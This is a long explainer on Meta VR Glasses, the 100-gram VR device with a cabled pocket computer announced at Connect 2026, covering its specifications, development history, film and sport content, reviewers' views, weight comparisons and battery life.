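# Meta VR Glasses, the 100-gram device announced at Connect 2026

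## What Meta announced in September 2026

Meta VR Glasses are goggle-like virtual-reality (VR) glasses that weigh about 100 grams and connect by a thin cable to a phone-sized pocket computer, which Meta calls the puck. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, introduced them on 23 September 2026 at Connect, the company's yearly conference, in Menlo Park, California. They will cost $1,299.99 in the United States, and Meta plans to start selling them in spring 2027. Because they are not yet on sale, the specifications come from Meta, and people who have written about wearing them did so after short demonstrations.

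The hour-long keynote covered the VR glasses, AI and Meta's smart glasses. The smart glasses look like ordinary spectacles and have speakers, microphones and usually a camera, but do not put the wearer in a virtual scene. Zuckerberg said Meta had decided to "build fewer VR devices and only release them when we have real breakthroughs" (Herrera, 2026, *Meta announces new lightweight virtual reality glasses to one-up Apple's Vision Pro*). He also showed the Muse Charm, a keychain-sized gadget for talking to Muse, the personal AI agent that Meta released the same month. Meta did not announce a new model of the Quest, its existing line of VR headsets.

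Meta (2026) titled its announcement "A Cinema, Courtside Seat, and Workspace in Just 100 Grams" and promised glasses that people can "comfortably wear for hours". Games came fourth in the pitch, according to *Meta Connect 2026* (2026), a news guide to the event. Most of the content Meta listed was video: 3D films on Disney+ from November 2026, 3D releases in 2027 with film director James Cameron's company Lightstorm Vision, and more than 100 live sports events a year. Takahashi (2026) reported in *Meta VR Glasses are coming in spring 2027 with 5K viewing* that the glasses will have more than 75 games at launch that need only hand gestures, plus hundreds more streamed through Xbox Cloud Gaming.

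### Date, countries and pre-orders

In the week of the keynote, Meta gave the US release date as spring 2027, while its pages for other regions gave "early 2027". It had not opened pre-orders, but its product page took email addresses from people who wanted launch news. Nor had it set a price for every country. Japan's was still undecided on 24 September, according to *本体約100gのVR端末「Meta VR Glasses」発表 27年春発売* (2026), a report from the Japanese mobile-phone news site ケータイ Watch.

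Meta's record gives some reason to trust the date. *Meta Connect 2026* counts five products since 2023 that Meta announced at the conference with both a price and a date, and all five shipped on time. But five is a small sample, and half a year is a long time between announcement and shipping. Road to VR's *Meta Unveils Quest 3 Pre-orders, Release Date, Specs & More* (2023) recorded that Meta took pre-orders for the Quest 3 headset the same day it gave the full details at Connect 2023, and set shipping for 10 October, about two weeks later. Meta had also already delayed the VR Glasses once before the public had seen them.

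### How a VR headset works

A VR headset has a small display in front of each eye. The displays show the same scene from slightly different viewpoints, as the two eyes would see it in life, and the brain merges the pictures into one scene with depth. Nobody can focus on a screen a few centimetres away, so a lens between each eye and its display makes the picture appear farther away and fill more of the wearer's vision. Meta VR Glasses use pancake lenses, which bounce the light back and forth inside the lens so that the display can sit close behind it. This allows a much thinner front than a single simple lens would.

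The picture also has to change as the wearer's head moves. Motion sensors register each turn and tilt. Outward-facing cameras film the room, and software uses the shifting images to work out how far the head has moved. The computer then redraws the picture for each eye from the new position, many times a second. If it does this fast enough, a virtual object seems to stay in place while the wearer walks around it. Delays make the scene appear to sway, and the wearer may feel sick.

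Field of view is the angle the picture fills in front of the eyes, in degrees across and up. Pixels per degree (PPD), the number of pixels within one degree of vision, measures sharpness. For a given display, a wider field of view means fewer pixels per degree. For example, 2,000 pixels spread over 100 degrees give an average of 20 PPD, while spreading them over 50 degrees gives 40. Meta chose a sharper but narrower picture for the glasses than for the Quest 3, with 37 PPD across 70 degrees compared with 25 PPD across about 110.

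Passthrough is live camera video of the room, shown on the displays inside the device. A VR headset needs it because the displays are opaque and block the wearer's view straight ahead. Augmented-reality glasses have clear lenses and add images on top of the wearer's direct view of the room. UploadVR's *Project Phoenix*, a dossier that the VR news site kept on the device before its release, places it firmly among VR headsets, alongside the Quest 3, though the name "VR Glasses" and the slim shape could suggest augmented-reality glasses. With passthrough on, the wearer can see a virtual cinema screen hanging in a real living room, which the industry calls mixed reality.

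Meta VR Glasses have an open periphery. The wearer sees the room straight ahead as video, but the sides and bottom are uncovered, so the real world is directly visible there. Optional light blockers attach to the frame and cover these gaps to shut out the surroundings.

Eye tracking uses cameras inside the device to measure where the wearer is looking. Hand tracking uses cameras to follow the wearer's bare hands, so gestures replace a controller. Together they let the wearer look at a button and pinch finger and thumb to press it. Eye tracking also reduces the computing needed, because the device can draw full detail only where the wearer is looking, which is called foveated rendering. The Quest 3 has hand tracking but no eye tracking.

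### The glasses and the puck

A Quest headset carries its displays, processor and battery on the wearer's head. In the new device, the processor, battery and storage "all moved out of the frames and into a puck" (Horaczek, 2026, *Meta's new $1,300 VR Glasses*). The magnesium-alloy frame on the wearer's face holds the displays, lenses, cameras and other sensors. It rests on nose pads, has no strap and needs no fan.

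*Meta VR Glasses Officially Announced, Shipping Spring 2027 For $1300* (Heaney, 2026) reported that the glasses have no computing of their own, not even a small chip for tracking. The cameras and sensors send their data down the cable to the puck, which works out where the head, eyes and hands are, draws the two images and sends them back. The cable also carries power, so the glasses don't work when unplugged. Apple's Vision Pro and Samsung's Galaxy XR headsets also connect to a pack by cable, but their packs hold only a battery.

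The puck weighs about 300 grams and clips to a pocket or a bag. According to Gizchina's *Meta VR Glasses Weigh 100g and Get IMAX Enhanced Certification* (2026), it has 12 GB of memory, 128 GB of storage and a Snapdragon Reality Elite, Qualcomm's new top processor for this class of device. Meta claims up to three hours of video on a charge.

The puck runs Horizon OS, the same operating system as the Quest 3, and Heaney reported that it supports all the same content at a higher resolution. Buyers will therefore have many existing apps and games available on the first day, though many of the games are designed for a pair of controllers.

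### What the price includes

The $1,299.99 price covers the glasses and the puck, but not controllers. Buyers can get Meta's Touch Plus controllers separately or pair a set from a Quest 3 or the cheaper Quest 3S. Some shops will also sell a bundle that includes controllers.

Whether the light blockers come with the device is less clear. Heaney calls them optional, which could mean that they are included or that they are a separate purchase. Meta did both with the Quest Pro, an expensive 2022 headset that also had an open periphery. Partial blockers came in the box and full ones were sold separately, according to Meta's launch post.

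People who wear glasses may have to pay extra for prescription lens inserts, as they do with the Quest 3. Before the reveal, UploadVR found signs of such inserts in Meta's software, apparently made by the optician Zenni Optical. The owner would have to pair them with the device so that it could correct the image for the lenses. The other likely extra purchase is a microSD card for storing downloads, such as films for a flight. The puck has a slot that takes cards of up to 1 TB.

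### From the Quest line to Phoenix

The first Quest came out in 2019, when Meta was still called Facebook. It was attractive because everything was in the headset, so it needed no PC, phone or external sensors. Meta kept that all-in-one design for the Quest 2 (2020), the Quest Pro (2022), the Quest 3 (2023) and the Quest 3S (2024).

Meta had been planning a direct successor to the Quest Pro, codenamed La Jolla, but cancelled it over the cost of the displays and other parts. Soon afterwards, in 2024, the technology publication The Information reported on a prototype named Puffin, "a bulky pair of glasses" that weighed under 110 grams, had no controllers, and kept its battery and computer in a separate puck. Meta reportedly hoped to ship it in 2027.

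In June 2025, UploadVR's sources said Meta was putting this device ahead of a conventional Quest 4 and aiming for 2026. Days later, The Wall Street Journal reported on a headset codenamed Loma that would cost less than $1,000, and within about a month The Information reported the name Phoenix. UploadVR believes Phoenix was the project and Loma was the specific hardware design within it.

None of this appeared at Connect 2025. Tom's Guide, covering the event live, was still hoping for a headset, perhaps from the computer maker Asus, which was working on one with Meta's operating system. The hardware Meta presented was smart glasses, including a new Ray-Ban Meta from $379. UploadVR's roundup of VR news included a new software engine for Horizon Worlds, Meta's social platform.

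In December 2025, Business Insider obtained internal memos that moved Phoenix from the second half of 2026 to the first half of 2027. Android Central's *Meta reportedly pushes the release of new mixed-reality glasses to 2027* repeated the stated purpose of the delay, which was "a lot more breathing room to get the details right". That same month, a writer for UploadVR saw development units and published a sketch. The following summer, outsiders extracted blurred pictures of the device, including its nose pads, from Meta's software files.

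Meta unveiled Phoenix as Meta VR Glasses. *Meta Connect 2026* explicitly identifies the two as the same device, and their designs match in weight class, puck, open sides and chip. Pero (2026) wrote in *Meta VR Glasses Hands-On* that the reveal may have been an anticlimax for anyone who had followed the leaks. Some of the reporting was wrong, however, most notably on price.

| | Reported before the reveal | Announced on 23 September 2026 |
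|---|---|---|
| Weight | Under 110 g (2024) | About 100 g, plus a puck of about 300 g |
| Price | Under $1,000 (June 2025) | $1,299.99 |
| Release | 2026, then the first half of 2027 | Spring 2027 |
| Pixels per eye | 2560 × 2560 (March 2026) | 2412 × 2288 |
| Controls | Eyes and hands, no controllers (2024) | Eyes and hands, controllers optional |
| Name | Possibly Pegasus (August 2026) | Meta VR Glasses |

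The memos also described a new Quest built for immersive gaming. UploadVR expected that headset, probably the Quest 4, in late 2027 or in 2028. Meta did not announce it at Connect, so the Quest 3 and 3S remain its conventional headsets for now.

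## Whether it replaces the headset: Meta's case, and reviewers for and against

Haddick (2026) concluded in *Meta Promises Lightweight VR Multimedia Headset, Launching in Spring 2027* that Meta positions the VR Glasses primarily for multimedia.

Meta still wants people to play games on the glasses. Andrew Bosworth, the company's chief technology officer, told the Connect audience that "VR gaming is alive and well". Pero (2026), in *VR Headsets Are So Cooked*, explained that Bosworth had to say so because Meta had closed VR game studios and cut back its VR work earlier in the year. But the uses that Meta puts first depend more on a sharp, comfortable screen than on the wide view that makes a game absorbing. Someone who mostly watches films in VR and someone who mostly plays active games could reasonably reach opposite verdicts on the device.

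### Films

VR devices suit 3D films because each eye has its own display. Cinemas have to project the pictures for both eyes onto one screen and separate them with filter glasses, which dims the image. Television makers stopped making 3D sets in the 2010s, so most people have had no good way to watch these films at home. In *Disney's 3D movies shine on Meta's Quest 3*, Hardawar (2026) welcomed the chance to see *Avatar* at home in 3D and at a high frame rate (more than the usual 24 frames per second).

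The glasses support three home-cinema formats. Dolby Vision carries scene-by-scene instructions for brightness and colour. Dolby Atmos places individual sounds around and above the listener. IMAX Enhanced certifies home equipment, and films in the programme can play in IMAX's taller picture shape. According to GameBusiness.jp's *Metaが3D映画やスポーツ配信を大幅拡充、Questにも一部提供* (2026), the glasses are the first VR device to receive the IMAX certification.

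Heaney also called the glasses the first VR device to support Dolby Atmos. But *Disney+ App Update Brings 3D Movies & Immersive Environments To Quest* (Tocchio, 2026) reports that the Quest had a Disney+ app with Atmos by November. So Atmos alone is a weak reason to choose the glasses over a Quest.

Disney is the most prominent film partner. On 11 November it added 60 films in 3D to its app for the Quest 3 and 3S, including *Black Panther*, *The Avengers*, *Star Wars: The Force Awakens* and the live-action *Beauty and the Beast*. It also added virtual rooms based on the films, so a viewer can watch *Star Wars* on the desert planet Tatooine or *Monsters, Inc.* on its "Scare Floor". Disney+ planned to offer the 3D films only in some countries at first.

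For the launch of the glasses, Disney's effects company Industrial Light & Magic (ILM) is preparing VR Enhanced Cinema, a format that plays a film in 3D while matching scenery and effects appear in the space around the viewer. The first two titles will be *Avengers: Infinity War* and the original *Star Wars*. The glasses' narrow 70-degree field of view could weaken the format, because a large virtual screen leaves little room for anything around it. ILM is also working with National Geographic on an app of 180-degree 3D video.

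GameBusiness.jp reported that Peacock, HBO Max and Paramount+ will offer 3D catalogues for the first time. Prime Video, YouTube, DIRECTV, AMC+, Crunchyroll, Plex and Tubi will provide only 2D video through a TV app, which subscribers would watch on a large private screen. Netflix is not on the list, though the list is not exhaustive.

Meta also has some exclusive titles, including the 3D versions of *Hit Me Hard and Soft: The Tour*, a concert film that the singer Billie Eilish directed with James Cameron, and *Stuntnuts*, a Matthew Vaughn action film due in 2027. In *Open Season*, a 180-degree 3D series, the basketball player Draymond Green goes through therapy during the NBA season.

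Meta also rents and sells films itself. By 20 November it was offering more than 150 in 3D to Quest 3 and 3S owners in the United States (Luna, 2026, *Quest Gets 3D Movie Rentals & Purchases In The US*). In September it had promised "hundreds" of films for late 2026 and "thousands" internationally by the time the glasses go on sale. Those larger numbers probably include 2D films, since GameBusiness.jp described the catalogue as including 3D titles from the studio Lionsgate, so there may not be thousands of films in 3D when the glasses launch.

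All the films available so far also play on a Quest 3, which costs $600, less than half the price of the glasses. Hardawar thought Disney's films already "shine" on the Quest 3. The catalogue is therefore a reason to own some kind of VR device, and the reasons to choose the glasses are a sharper picture with deeper blacks, the IMAX versions, and less weight on the face during a two-hour film. The glasses' narrow field of view should matter less for films than for other uses, because a cinema screen seen from a middle row usually fills well under 70 degrees.

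### Live sport

The sports broadcasts use 180-degree 3D video. A two-lens camera beside the court or pitch records everything in front of it. Viewers can look around by turning their heads, but they always see the game from the camera's position.

ESPN, the American sports broadcaster, is the first partner. GameBusiness.jp reported that ESPN's "Immersive Sports" coverage, in 8K, would start on the Quest with the 2026 college football season. Meta has promised a larger yearly programme, starting after the glasses go on sale, with partners that include Major League Baseball (MLB), NBC Sports, TNT Sports and the mixed-martial-arts company UFC.

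These partners are mostly American, and leagues usually sell broadcasting rights country by country, so buyers in Japan or Germany may not get the same line-up. TNT Sports is a brand in both the United States and Britain, so it is unclear from the name alone where its events will be available. A deal with a broadcaster also may not cover every match the broadcaster shows.

Sport may also benefit less than films from the sharper displays. An 8K picture is about 7,680 pixels wide. If that width is split between the two eyes, as is common in 3D video of this kind, each eye gets 3,840 pixels across 180 degrees, or about 21 pixels per degree. The Quest 3 can show 25 and the glasses 37, so the video would limit sharpness on both. But Pero, who watched a New York Knicks basketball clip and a Billie Eilish concert on the glasses, did not see the obvious fuzziness typical of a Quest 3 in the concert.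 The lenses, the type of display and the quality of the video file also affect how clear the picture looks.

The narrower view is a clearer disadvantage. The wearer sees well under half of the 180 degrees at once and would have to turn further than on a Quest 3 to follow play from one end of a court to the other.

The table shows which of the promised films and events had reached viewers by late November 2026.

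| Content | Partner | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 60 films in 3D, with themed viewing rooms | Disney+ | Available on Quest 3 and 3S |
| More than 150 3D films to rent or buy, including the Eilish concert | Meta's own store | Available on Quest 3 and 3S in the US |
| College football in 180-degree video | ESPN | Announced for Quest, 2026 season |
| 3D catalogues | Peacock, HBO Max, Paramount+ | Announced |
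| Two films with effects around the viewer | ILM | Announced for the glasses' launch |
| More than 100 sports events a year | MLB, NBC Sports, TNT Sports, UFC and others | Announced for after the launch |
| Well-known films in 3D for the first time | Lightstorm Vision | Announced for 2027 |

Other parts of the pitch, such as the virtual office and the long flight, illustrate what someone might do with the device and do not depend on a content deal. The "courtside seat" is partly an illustration too, since the Knicks clip gives an idea of how basketball would look but does not show which games will be live.

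### Work, browsing and flights

For work, the glasses can place several virtual screens in front of the wearer. Pero tried three and looked back and forth between them. Takahashi says the displays are sharp enough to make text easy to read. Meta gives the example of a long flight, when the wearer could work on a private screen. Web browsing has similar requirements but involves less typing.

The wearer can type on any flat surface with a feature called Surface Keyboard. When the wearer places both hands on a desk, the device scans it and draws a keyboard there. Only the wearer can see the keyboard, because it appears in the displays and is not projected onto the desk. The cameras track the fingers to register each tap.

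Pero liked Surface Keyboard on the Quest but found it slightly laggy on the glasses, which Pero thought might be a fault in the demonstration. The delay would be a serious problem in a finished product, because typists can't feel where the keys are on a bare desk and need to see the result at once. Even at a modest 40 words a minute, they press more than three keys a second. A physical keyboard is the obvious alternative. Quest headsets can connect to one by Bluetooth, and the glasses should be able to, since the puck runs the same operating system.

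The flight is perhaps the most persuasive of Meta's work examples. A passenger has little space, may want privacy and has hours to fill. With the open periphery, they could still partly see the tray table and the cabin crew. The Quest's Disney+ app allows downloads, so watching a film would not have to depend on the plane's Wi-Fi.

Meta says the glasses can play up to three hours of video on a charge. That would not cover a long flight, or even the second *Avatar* film, which lasts three hours and 12 minutes. A turning aircraft can also disrupt a VR device's tracking, because the motion sensors register the turn while the cameras record a cabin that appears still. Meta added a Travel Mode to the Quest in 2024 to deal with this, and the glasses will need something similar.

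Pero could not imagine choosing to work on three virtual monitors but thought they might be useful on a plane, though Pero joked that the wearer would seem to be staring into the head of the person in the next seat.

### Reviewers who think the form is right

Pero makes the most detailed argument that glasses will replace headsets. The VR Glasses cover the same range of uses as the Quest, since they can show the room through passthrough, play the Quest's games and display work screens. Pero found them better at most of these, with a clearer picture and quicker control by eyes and hands, and they put far less weight on the head. The drawback is the puck and its cable, which bothered Pero less than the weight of a whole computer on the nose and forehead. On this reasoning, the Quest's main remaining advantages are a wider view and better protection from outside light. Pero was unsure where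 that leaves headsets, but concluded that "VR glasses are the thing I want".

This strongly supports the form of the device, but gives weaker support to Meta's leading uses. Two days earlier, Pero had doubted that glasses would become a personal first choice for watching things, and had not wanted to work in them either. Pero liked the idea of getting everything a Quest does without having to wear one.

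In Tom's Guide's *I just wore Meta's new VR glasses*, Scott Younker described headsets as bulky, isolating and not very useful, and admitted to being sceptical before the trial, but concluded that "clunky headsets are officially dead". This change of mind is useful evidence because Meta needs to attract people who have rejected headsets, and bulk was one of Younker's complaints. But Younker was judging a demonstration, and enjoying one is easier than justifying a $1,300 purchase.

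Most of the other enthusiastic reviewers compared the glasses with Apple's Vision Pro. Gallagher (2026), in *I tried the Meta VR glasses*, called them "the headset Apple should have made" and thought they looked good enough to wear in public. A second Tom's Guide article, *I tried the Meta VR Glasses*, described them as exactly what its writer wanted from the Apple Vision Air, a long-rumoured lighter headset. Android Central's *Meta made a VR headset that's 83% lighter and 60% smaller* also praised the reduction in weight and size. TechRadar's *I've worn the Meta VR Glasses* went furthest, calling them easily the best VR headset since the Quest 2, and gave their weight, a sixth of the Vision Pro's, as the "one big reason" they threaten Apple.

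Meta encouraged comparison with the Vision Pro. Zuckerberg joked about that headset's weight on stage, according to *My take on Meta VR Glasses* (Skarredghost, 2026), an opinion piece by a VR blogger who attended the launch. Skarredghost thought the comparison was partly fair, since both companies designed their devices for watching and working. But the devices differ in specifications, release date and intended buyers. Skarredghost also suspected that years of hype had led people to expect a light Vision Pro, so Meta was getting credit because its glasses looked like the product they had imagined.

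The verdict depends on which headset the glasses are compared with. They are lighter and less expensive than a Vision Pro, which now costs $3,700. They are also lighter than a Quest 3, but they cost more than twice as much and show a narrower view. Praise for the glasses over Apple's headset is therefore little help to a Quest owner deciding whether to switch.

The press also agreed less widely than the number of favourable articles suggests. Tom's Guide, TechRadar, T3 (which published Gallagher's article) and Android Central all belong to the publisher Future, and six positive articles from one company are weaker evidence than six from separate companies.

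CNET's Scott Stein was more measured on the podcast *Tech News Weekly*. He found the glasses light and more comfortable than most competing devices, according to TWiT's *Meta Unveils New VR Glasses* (2026), an AI-generated summary that a person reviewed. The summary also says they look like oversized glasses and would not pass for normal eyewear, while Gallagher was more positive about wearing them in public.

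### Reviewers who find it less immersive

Karissa Bell of Engadget tried the glasses and liked the controls, and the headline of Bell's hands-on report (2026) calls hand and eye tracking "so much better than a controller". But Bell also described the product as "a more portable but less immersive device", which Meta had shown instead of a new Quest. On that view, there is still a reason to make headsets, because they are more immersive.

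With the optional light blockers attached, the wearer sees a 70-degree picture surrounded by darkness. Heaney expected this to feel "far less immersive than a Quest headset", whose picture extends much further towards the edges of vision.

Heaney suggested leaving the blockers off and using passthrough. The video of the room then roughly lines up with the real room around it, so the edge of the narrow display is less noticeable than it would be against darkness. A virtual cinema screen or monitor can appear to hang in a room that fills the wearer's whole vision. Heaney noted the irony that a product called VR Glasses might work best when it isn't showing a fully virtual world.

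The same reasoning suggests a difficulty for games and films that replace the room entirely. If the displays show a spaceship, the wearer must either see the sofa at the edges or cover the gaps and accept a dark border. A Quest user does not have to make that choice. Heaney's argument favours using the glasses for cinema screens and desk work, the uses Meta advertises most, but counts against them as a replacement for a gaming headset.

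Heaney was predicting from the design and specifications, and Pero's experience partly supports the prediction. Pero called the field of view "easily the biggest downside" and the difference from the Quest 3 very noticeable, but would not quite describe it as tunnel vision. Pero wrote after the first trial that the concert and the Knicks clip "really did feel like VR", though the room was fairly dim, so the uncovered sides would have been less distracting than in daylight.

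The harshest criticism came from VR enthusiasts. According to Skarredghost, they distrust Meta and think the low field of view destroys immersion, like looking through binoculars. They also doubt that small glasses will stay in place during very active games. Meta plans a special strap for fitness, but Skarredghost still expected a Quest to be more stable. Some enthusiasts own expensive PCs and wide-view headsets, and would rather Meta built a successor to the Oculus Rift, its old line of PC-connected headsets. Vision Pro owners also complained about the field of view, though Skarredghost attributed much of their reaction to loyalty to Apple.

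Skarredghost defended the glasses, arguing that every product is a compromise and that their loudest critics are not the people Meta made them for. Apple prioritised picture quality in the Vision Pro and accepted other drawbacks, while Meta prioritised weight. This defence is fair, but it also implies that the glasses do not replace a headset for everyone. If people who want maximum immersion or very active games are outside the target market, they will still need something like a Quest.

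"Immersive" also has more than one meaning in these reviews. Heaney uses it to mean how much of the wearer's vision the virtual scene fills. TechRadar's *Meta's VR glasses gave me something Vision Pro and Galaxy XR haven't* uses it differently, saying the glasses gave its writer "a reason to stay immersed" and that the writer did not want to take them off. The two verdicts are compatible, because a device that fills less of the view can still hold someone's attention for longer, particularly if it is comfortable. A buyer has to decide which kind of immersion matters more.

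### What reviewers tried, and for how long

Pero's demonstration lasted 20 minutes. It began with a short calibration, in which the wearer looks at a series of dots and pinches at each one. Pero then watched the Eilish concert and the Knicks clip, played the rhythm game *Beat Saber*, streamed the racing game *Forza* through Xbox Cloud Gaming, and tried the three monitors and the Surface Keyboard. The six activities averaged little more than three minutes each.

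The selection suited Meta because it included a singer whose concert film Meta was about to sell exclusively, the kind of sports video it was promoting, and a well-known VR game it owns. Reviewers depended on Meta for access, so it could choose the room and the programme. Such demonstrations are normal in the industry, and the impressions can still be honest. But the product should do well in these conditions, so the faults reviewers noticed deserve attention. Pero noticed the slow keyboard, and Stein found that gestures and eye tracking worked well but could be more accurate.

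Pero found the glasses comfortable for 20 minutes, but that is little evidence of how much nose pressure, heat or eye tiredness a wearer would feel by the end of a two-hour film. *Forza* ran smoothly, but streamed games depend on the internet connection, and a buyer's home network may be worse than the one at Connect. Pero wanted to try the glasses in full sun before judging how well they handle outside light.

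Short trials also cannot show whether people will keep using the device. A new kind of screen that is exciting for 20 minutes may not be exciting in the third month. Meta's pitch is about habits, such as watching films regularly or working on every flight. Testing that pitch would require people to own the glasses for some time and choose when to put them on.

Reviewers tried the glasses at least five months before their planned release, so Meta has time to fix a laggy keyboard or improve the tracking. The field of view would be much harder to change because it depends on the displays and lenses.

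### Where the views part

Pero felt none of the usual tiredness in the face and head, and Stein considered comfort a highlight. But Pero wrote that the glasses only reduce a headset's problems, such as heat and marks on the forehead, though they reduce them greatly. No one has yet publicly tested Meta's claim that people can wear the glasses for hours. If it is true, it is the best reason to prefer them for films, even over a Quest that offers the same films.

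How much the narrower view matters depends on the activity. A film on a virtual screen can fit inside 70 degrees, but a game in which enemies approach from the side needs a wider view. The most useful test would be to play the same fully virtual game in a bright room with and without the light blockers, and then on a Quest 3.

Bell preferred hand and eye input to a controller, and Pero liked being able to put on the glasses and start. But many games in the Quest library still need controllers, and a newcomer who buys controllers to play them loses some of the simplicity that made the glasses attractive.

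At Connect, Zuckerberg described a future in which people reach personal AI agents through devices like this one, according to Takahashi. For Meta, then, the glasses are partly a way to use its assistant, Muse. The activities in Pero's account of the demonstration did not include using the assistant, and reviewers who discuss replacing headsets focus mainly on comfort, picture and control. People who distrust Meta, as many of Skarredghost's enthusiasts do, may see a closer link to its AI as a drawback.

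Pero thought the $1,300 price could seem reasonable to someone comparing the glasses with a Vision Pro. Haddick asked whether a lighter device and some immersive entertainment would persuade people who have so far ignored VR, a problem Apple also struggled with. Those people may not be comparing headsets at all, and could spend the same money on a large television the whole household can watch.

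## Weight, the pocket computer and how long it can be worn

Meta's promise that people can wear the glasses for hours depends mainly on their low weight, which Meta achieved by moving the heaviest parts into the pocket computer.

### How the glasses reach about 100 grams

The battery matters most for weight. A Quest 3 battery stores about 19 watt-hours, and lithium cells like those in phones hold roughly 250 watt-hours per kilogram. A battery of that size weighs nearly 80 grams, so putting one in the frame would almost double the weight of the glasses.

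Moving the processor to the puck also saves weight indirectly, because the frame doesn't need a heat sink, fan or strap. A chip that draws two detailed pictures many times a second gives off several watts of heat, so in a headset it needs a heat sink and usually a fan. These make the front heavier, so the headset then needs a strap to hold it up.

The VR Glasses' puck handles tracking as well as apps and graphics. In Orion, the prototype augmented-reality glasses that Meta showed in 2024, UploadVR reported that custom chips in the magnesium frame tracked the head, hands and eyes, while a wireless puck ran the apps and rendered the graphics.

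Orion's wireless link also meant that it needed a battery on the head. According to Road to VR, Andrew Bosworth has argued that "wireless compute pucks just really don't solve the problem", because that battery is a major source of weight and a radio limits how much data can pass. Orion weighed just under 100 grams, so a wireless design can be this light, but its picture had only 13 pixels per degree. The VR Glasses have 37 pixels per degree, or about eight times as many pixels in the same area of the view, which would be much harder to send by radio.

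The cable carries two pictures of 2412 × 2288 pixels, redrawn 120 times a second with 24 bits per pixel, which comes to about 32 gigabits a second before compression. It also carries the camera video in the other direction. According to Heaney, Meta uses optical fibre, which carries data as pulses of light and can stay thin and flexible at speeds where copper needs thick shielding. Since the cable also supplies power, it presumably has fine copper wires alongside the fibre.

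The displays and cameras still produce some heat in the frame. The frame's magnesium alloy is about a third lighter than aluminium and conducts heat far better than plastic. *Meta VR Glasses Announced* (Duro, 2026) describes the frame as a passive heat spreader, which draws heat away from the electronics and releases it to the air without a fan. The processor is in the puck, which could become warm in a trouser pocket during a long game.

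Smaller displays and lenses save weight as well, at the cost of a narrower view.

### What the weight comparisons leave out

Meta calls the glasses five times lighter than the Quest 3, which weighs 515 grams with its standard strap, according to Horaczek. The claim is accurate for the part worn on the head, since 100 grams is slightly less than a fifth of 515.

The other common comparison comes from Android Central's *I have no idea how Meta made a VR headset*, whose headline calls the glasses 83% lighter than Apple's Vision Pro. The article uses a weight of 600 grams for the Vision Pro, but the original 2024 model weighed 600 to 650 grams depending on the fit. Apple replaced that model in October 2025 with one that has an M5 chip and a heavier headband. Jewiss (2026), in *I Think Meta's $1,299 VR Glasses Just Solved The Form Factor*, gives the Vision Pro's weight as 26 to 28 ounces (about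 740 to 790 grams), which fits the newer model. The 83% figure therefore understates the difference from the Vision Pro that Apple sells now.

These comparisons leave out the puck and Apple's separate battery, which weighs 353 grams. Gizchina and Duro both put the puck's weight at about 300 grams, but neither gives a source, and Meta does not appear to have published a figure. The totals below are therefore estimates.

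| Compared with | Its weight on the head | Glasses lighter by | Its total weight with any battery pack | Glasses and puck lighter by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quest 3 | 515 g | 81% | 515 g | 22% |
| Vision Pro, 2024 model | 600–650 g | 83–85% | 953–1,003 g | 58–60% |
| Vision Pro, 2025 model | 740–790 g | 86–87% | 1,093–1,143 g | 63–65% |

Counting the puck shrinks the glasses' advantage over the Quest 3 most, because Meta has moved much of that headset's weight into the pocket. Weight on the head is still the better measure of comfort, since a puck in a pocket doesn't press on the nose or pull on the neck. The total matters more for travel. The glasses and puck together are only a little over 100 grams lighter than a Quest 3, and a spare battery would cancel that difference.

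The figure of about 100 grams may also exclude prescription lenses, light blockers and the planned fitness strap, all of which add weight. The glasses come in two sizes, as Android Central reported, and the larger may be slightly heavier. Ten extra grams would hardly matter on a Quest but would make the glasses 10% heavier.

### Three hours on a charge

Meta claims up to three hours of high-resolution video on a charge, the same as Apple claims for the current Vision Pro. That is enough for a two-hour film. Watching films throughout a flight from New York to Los Angeles, which takes around six hours, would take two full charges. An eight-hour working day would take nearly three, even if work used no more power than video.

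Gizchina reports that the puck supports 45-watt fast charging and can stay plugged in during use. This largely solves the battery problem at a desk, although the wearer then has one cable from the glasses to the puck and another from the puck to the wall.

On a plane, how long the glasses can run depends on the power supply at the seat. A mains socket with a suitable charger should be enough, but many older USB ports supply only about 10 watts, which may be less than the device uses. A large power bank could provide at least one more charge, but some airlines don't allow passengers to use them in flight.

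Meta's headline figure covers only video, which is relatively easy for the processor because it decodes existing pictures, whereas in a game it has to draw every one. Meta estimates that the Quest 3 lasts 2.9 hours for video, 2.4 for games and 1.5 for productivity. If the glasses followed the same pattern, three hours of video would mean about two and a half hours of games or an hour and a half of work.

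The Quest figures are only a rough guide, because the new device has a more efficient processor and uses eye tracking to reduce processing. Games streamed from Xbox Cloud Gaming may also drain the battery more slowly than games that run on the puck, since the puck receives them as video. But the Quest figures suggest that the battery may not last three hours in every use. Buyers who want several virtual monitors have particular reason for caution, because the three-hour claim may be least useful for the work uses Meta promotes.

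### Fit, heat and the cable

The VR Glasses rest on the nose and ears, whereas a Quest 3 presses against the forehead and cheeks through a soft surround and has a strap that carries part of the load around the head. The glasses weigh about twice as much as Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses, which are around 50 grams, and several times as much as most ordinary spectacles. The total force is much smaller than with a Quest, but a larger share of it falls on the small area of skin under the nose pads.

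According to Android Central, the nose pads are adjustable and the arms fold like those of normal glasses. Good adjustment could matter as much as a few grams, since a frame that slips down the nose also moves the lenses away from their best position. The wearer slides the lenses by hand to match the distance between their eyes. Prescription lenses attach with magnets, so two people with different eyesight can share the glasses by swapping the lenses, though sharing may be harder if they need different frame sizes.

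The same article says the glasses are "not intended to be worn all day". Meta promises comfort for "hours", which could mean the length of a film or most of an afternoon. According to Android Central, users put them on for an activity and take them off afterwards, unlike smart glasses that double as everyday spectacles.

Reviewers have praised the glasses' comfort. TechRadar called them "eminently comfortable" after a 45-minute trial on 5 November. Pero had 20 minutes with them at Connect, and another TechRadar writer had 30. Forty-five minutes is long enough to reveal a badly shaped nose pad or a frame that heats up quickly, but it is less than half the length of a two-hour film.

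Jewiss, who owns a Vision Pro and a Quest 3, often takes them off early because "my head has had enough", and considers weight the main reason people do or don't use a headset. That helps explain why Meta gave up so much to make the glasses light. Jewiss, writing from the announcement, expected the glasses to remove the problem entirely, but Pero thought they only reduced a headset's discomforts. Pero's account is better evidence because Pero had worn them.

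The cable is the main new inconvenience. It should matter least in an airline seat or on a sofa, where the wearer hardly moves. It could be more annoying in an active game, or for someone who gets up often and has to remember that the glasses are connected to the puck. Pero found the puck "pretty inoffensive" despite "a little heft", but wanted more time with it before deciding.

### Research on heavy headsets and long sessions

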